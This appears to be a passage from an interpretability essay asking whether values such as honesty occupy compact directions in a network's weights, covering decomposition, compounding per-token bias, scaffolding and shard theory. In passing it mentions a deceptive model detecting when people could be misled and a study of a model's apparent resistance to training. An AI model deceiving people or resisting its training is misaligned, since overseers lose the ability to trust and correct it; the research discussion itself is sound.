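Connections between mechanisms are also made of weights, so if some weights link prediction and comparison only when someone might be misled, a decomposition could in principle isolate them. This may be very hard in practice. VPD needed 150 subcomponents to account robustly for one pronoun, and its grouping procedure would probably miss parts that act at different tokens.

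A value could also consist of many small contributions. If a hundred mechanisms each add 0.1 to the score of an honest answer, removing any one of them barely lowers that score. By the description-length criterion, mechanisms that always act together should merge into one component, even if that component has rank 100. If each mechanism acts in a different situation, no single component would contain the value, although a person might still see one consistent trait in the network's behavior.

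Repeated sampling raises a different problem, because a bias that looks tiny in single predictions can appear to users as a strong preference. A language model produces one token at a time and receives its own output as input for the next. Suppose that at each token it has a 1% chance of turning the conversation to a particular subject and then staying there. Over 200 tokens, the chance that it does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

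Scaffolding, the software that runs a model in a loop with tools or memory, can add preferences. If a model writes a cautious plan only 10% of the time, but a program requests ten plans and selects a cautious one whenever there is one, the system will be cautious about 65% of the time with the same weights. Defenders of interpretability accept that this limits what a single run of the network can explain, but treat it as a separate issue from whether that run has understandable parts. A preference that builds up over 200 tokens still depends on whatever in the weights produces the 1%, though researchers would have to measure the effects of ablations over long texts to notice it.

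Sceptics would rather study outside causes, such as each company's style of training. Rao and colleagues' experiment gives this approach some support, since they explained the model's apparent resistance by comparing the lengths of the training answers, not by examining the adapter. Pope and Turner's definition of a shard also includes an outside cause, a history of similar reinforcement. Two networks with identical weights but different histories would always behave alike, yet by that definition they could have different shards. Anyone looking for shards in finished weights therefore has to define them by function alone.

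### Pressure for a shared feature

Some of the sceptics' opponents argue that training favours one shared feature in activation space for the contexts in which something matters, as in the earlier example of kings. The same argument applies to values such as honesty, where the relevant contexts are those in which someone could be left with a false belief. Deciding whether to correct a mistaken question, admit uncertainty or mention an exception depends on recognising these contexts, so training would favour a shared feature for them.

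The argument doesn't carry over directly to weight space, but it may have a limited consequence there. If three computations in one matrix read the same feature v and write u₁, u₂ and u₃, their sum is

u₁vᵀ + u₂vᵀ + u₃vᵀ = (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)vᵀ

which has rank one. Each matrix that uses the feature could therefore do so through a single direction in weight space, although the computations that follow could still be scattered.

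Even then, the feature would represent the situation rather than the value, because a deceptive model would also need to detect when people could form a false belief. Similarly, the maze network could track the cheese without going to it.

### What each position predicts

The disagreement leads to different predictions for experiments that researchers could run:

| Experiment | If values are directions in weight space | If only the relevant contexts have a shared feature | If values have no compact part |
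|---|---|---|---|
| Decompose updates from several runs that reinforce the same value | A few directions recur and affect the value in new situations | Directions vary, but many read the same feature | Directions match tasks, formats or quirks of the data |
| Remove the best candidate from the original weights | Choices change where the value matters, and abilities survive | The network responds less to the context, but its preference remains elsewhere | Little changes, or many abilities suffer |
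| Run the same weights in different scaffolds | The preference mostly persists | The network still recognises the context, but its choices may vary | The preference may change or disappear |

The closest existing result for the first experiment is some evidence against recurring directions. *Sparsity Curse* found that separate reinforcement-learning runs made nearly perpendicular updates to the same layer. However, it compared whole updates from models trained for reasoning. Two updates could both include a small component along the same value direction and still be nearly perpendicular overall.
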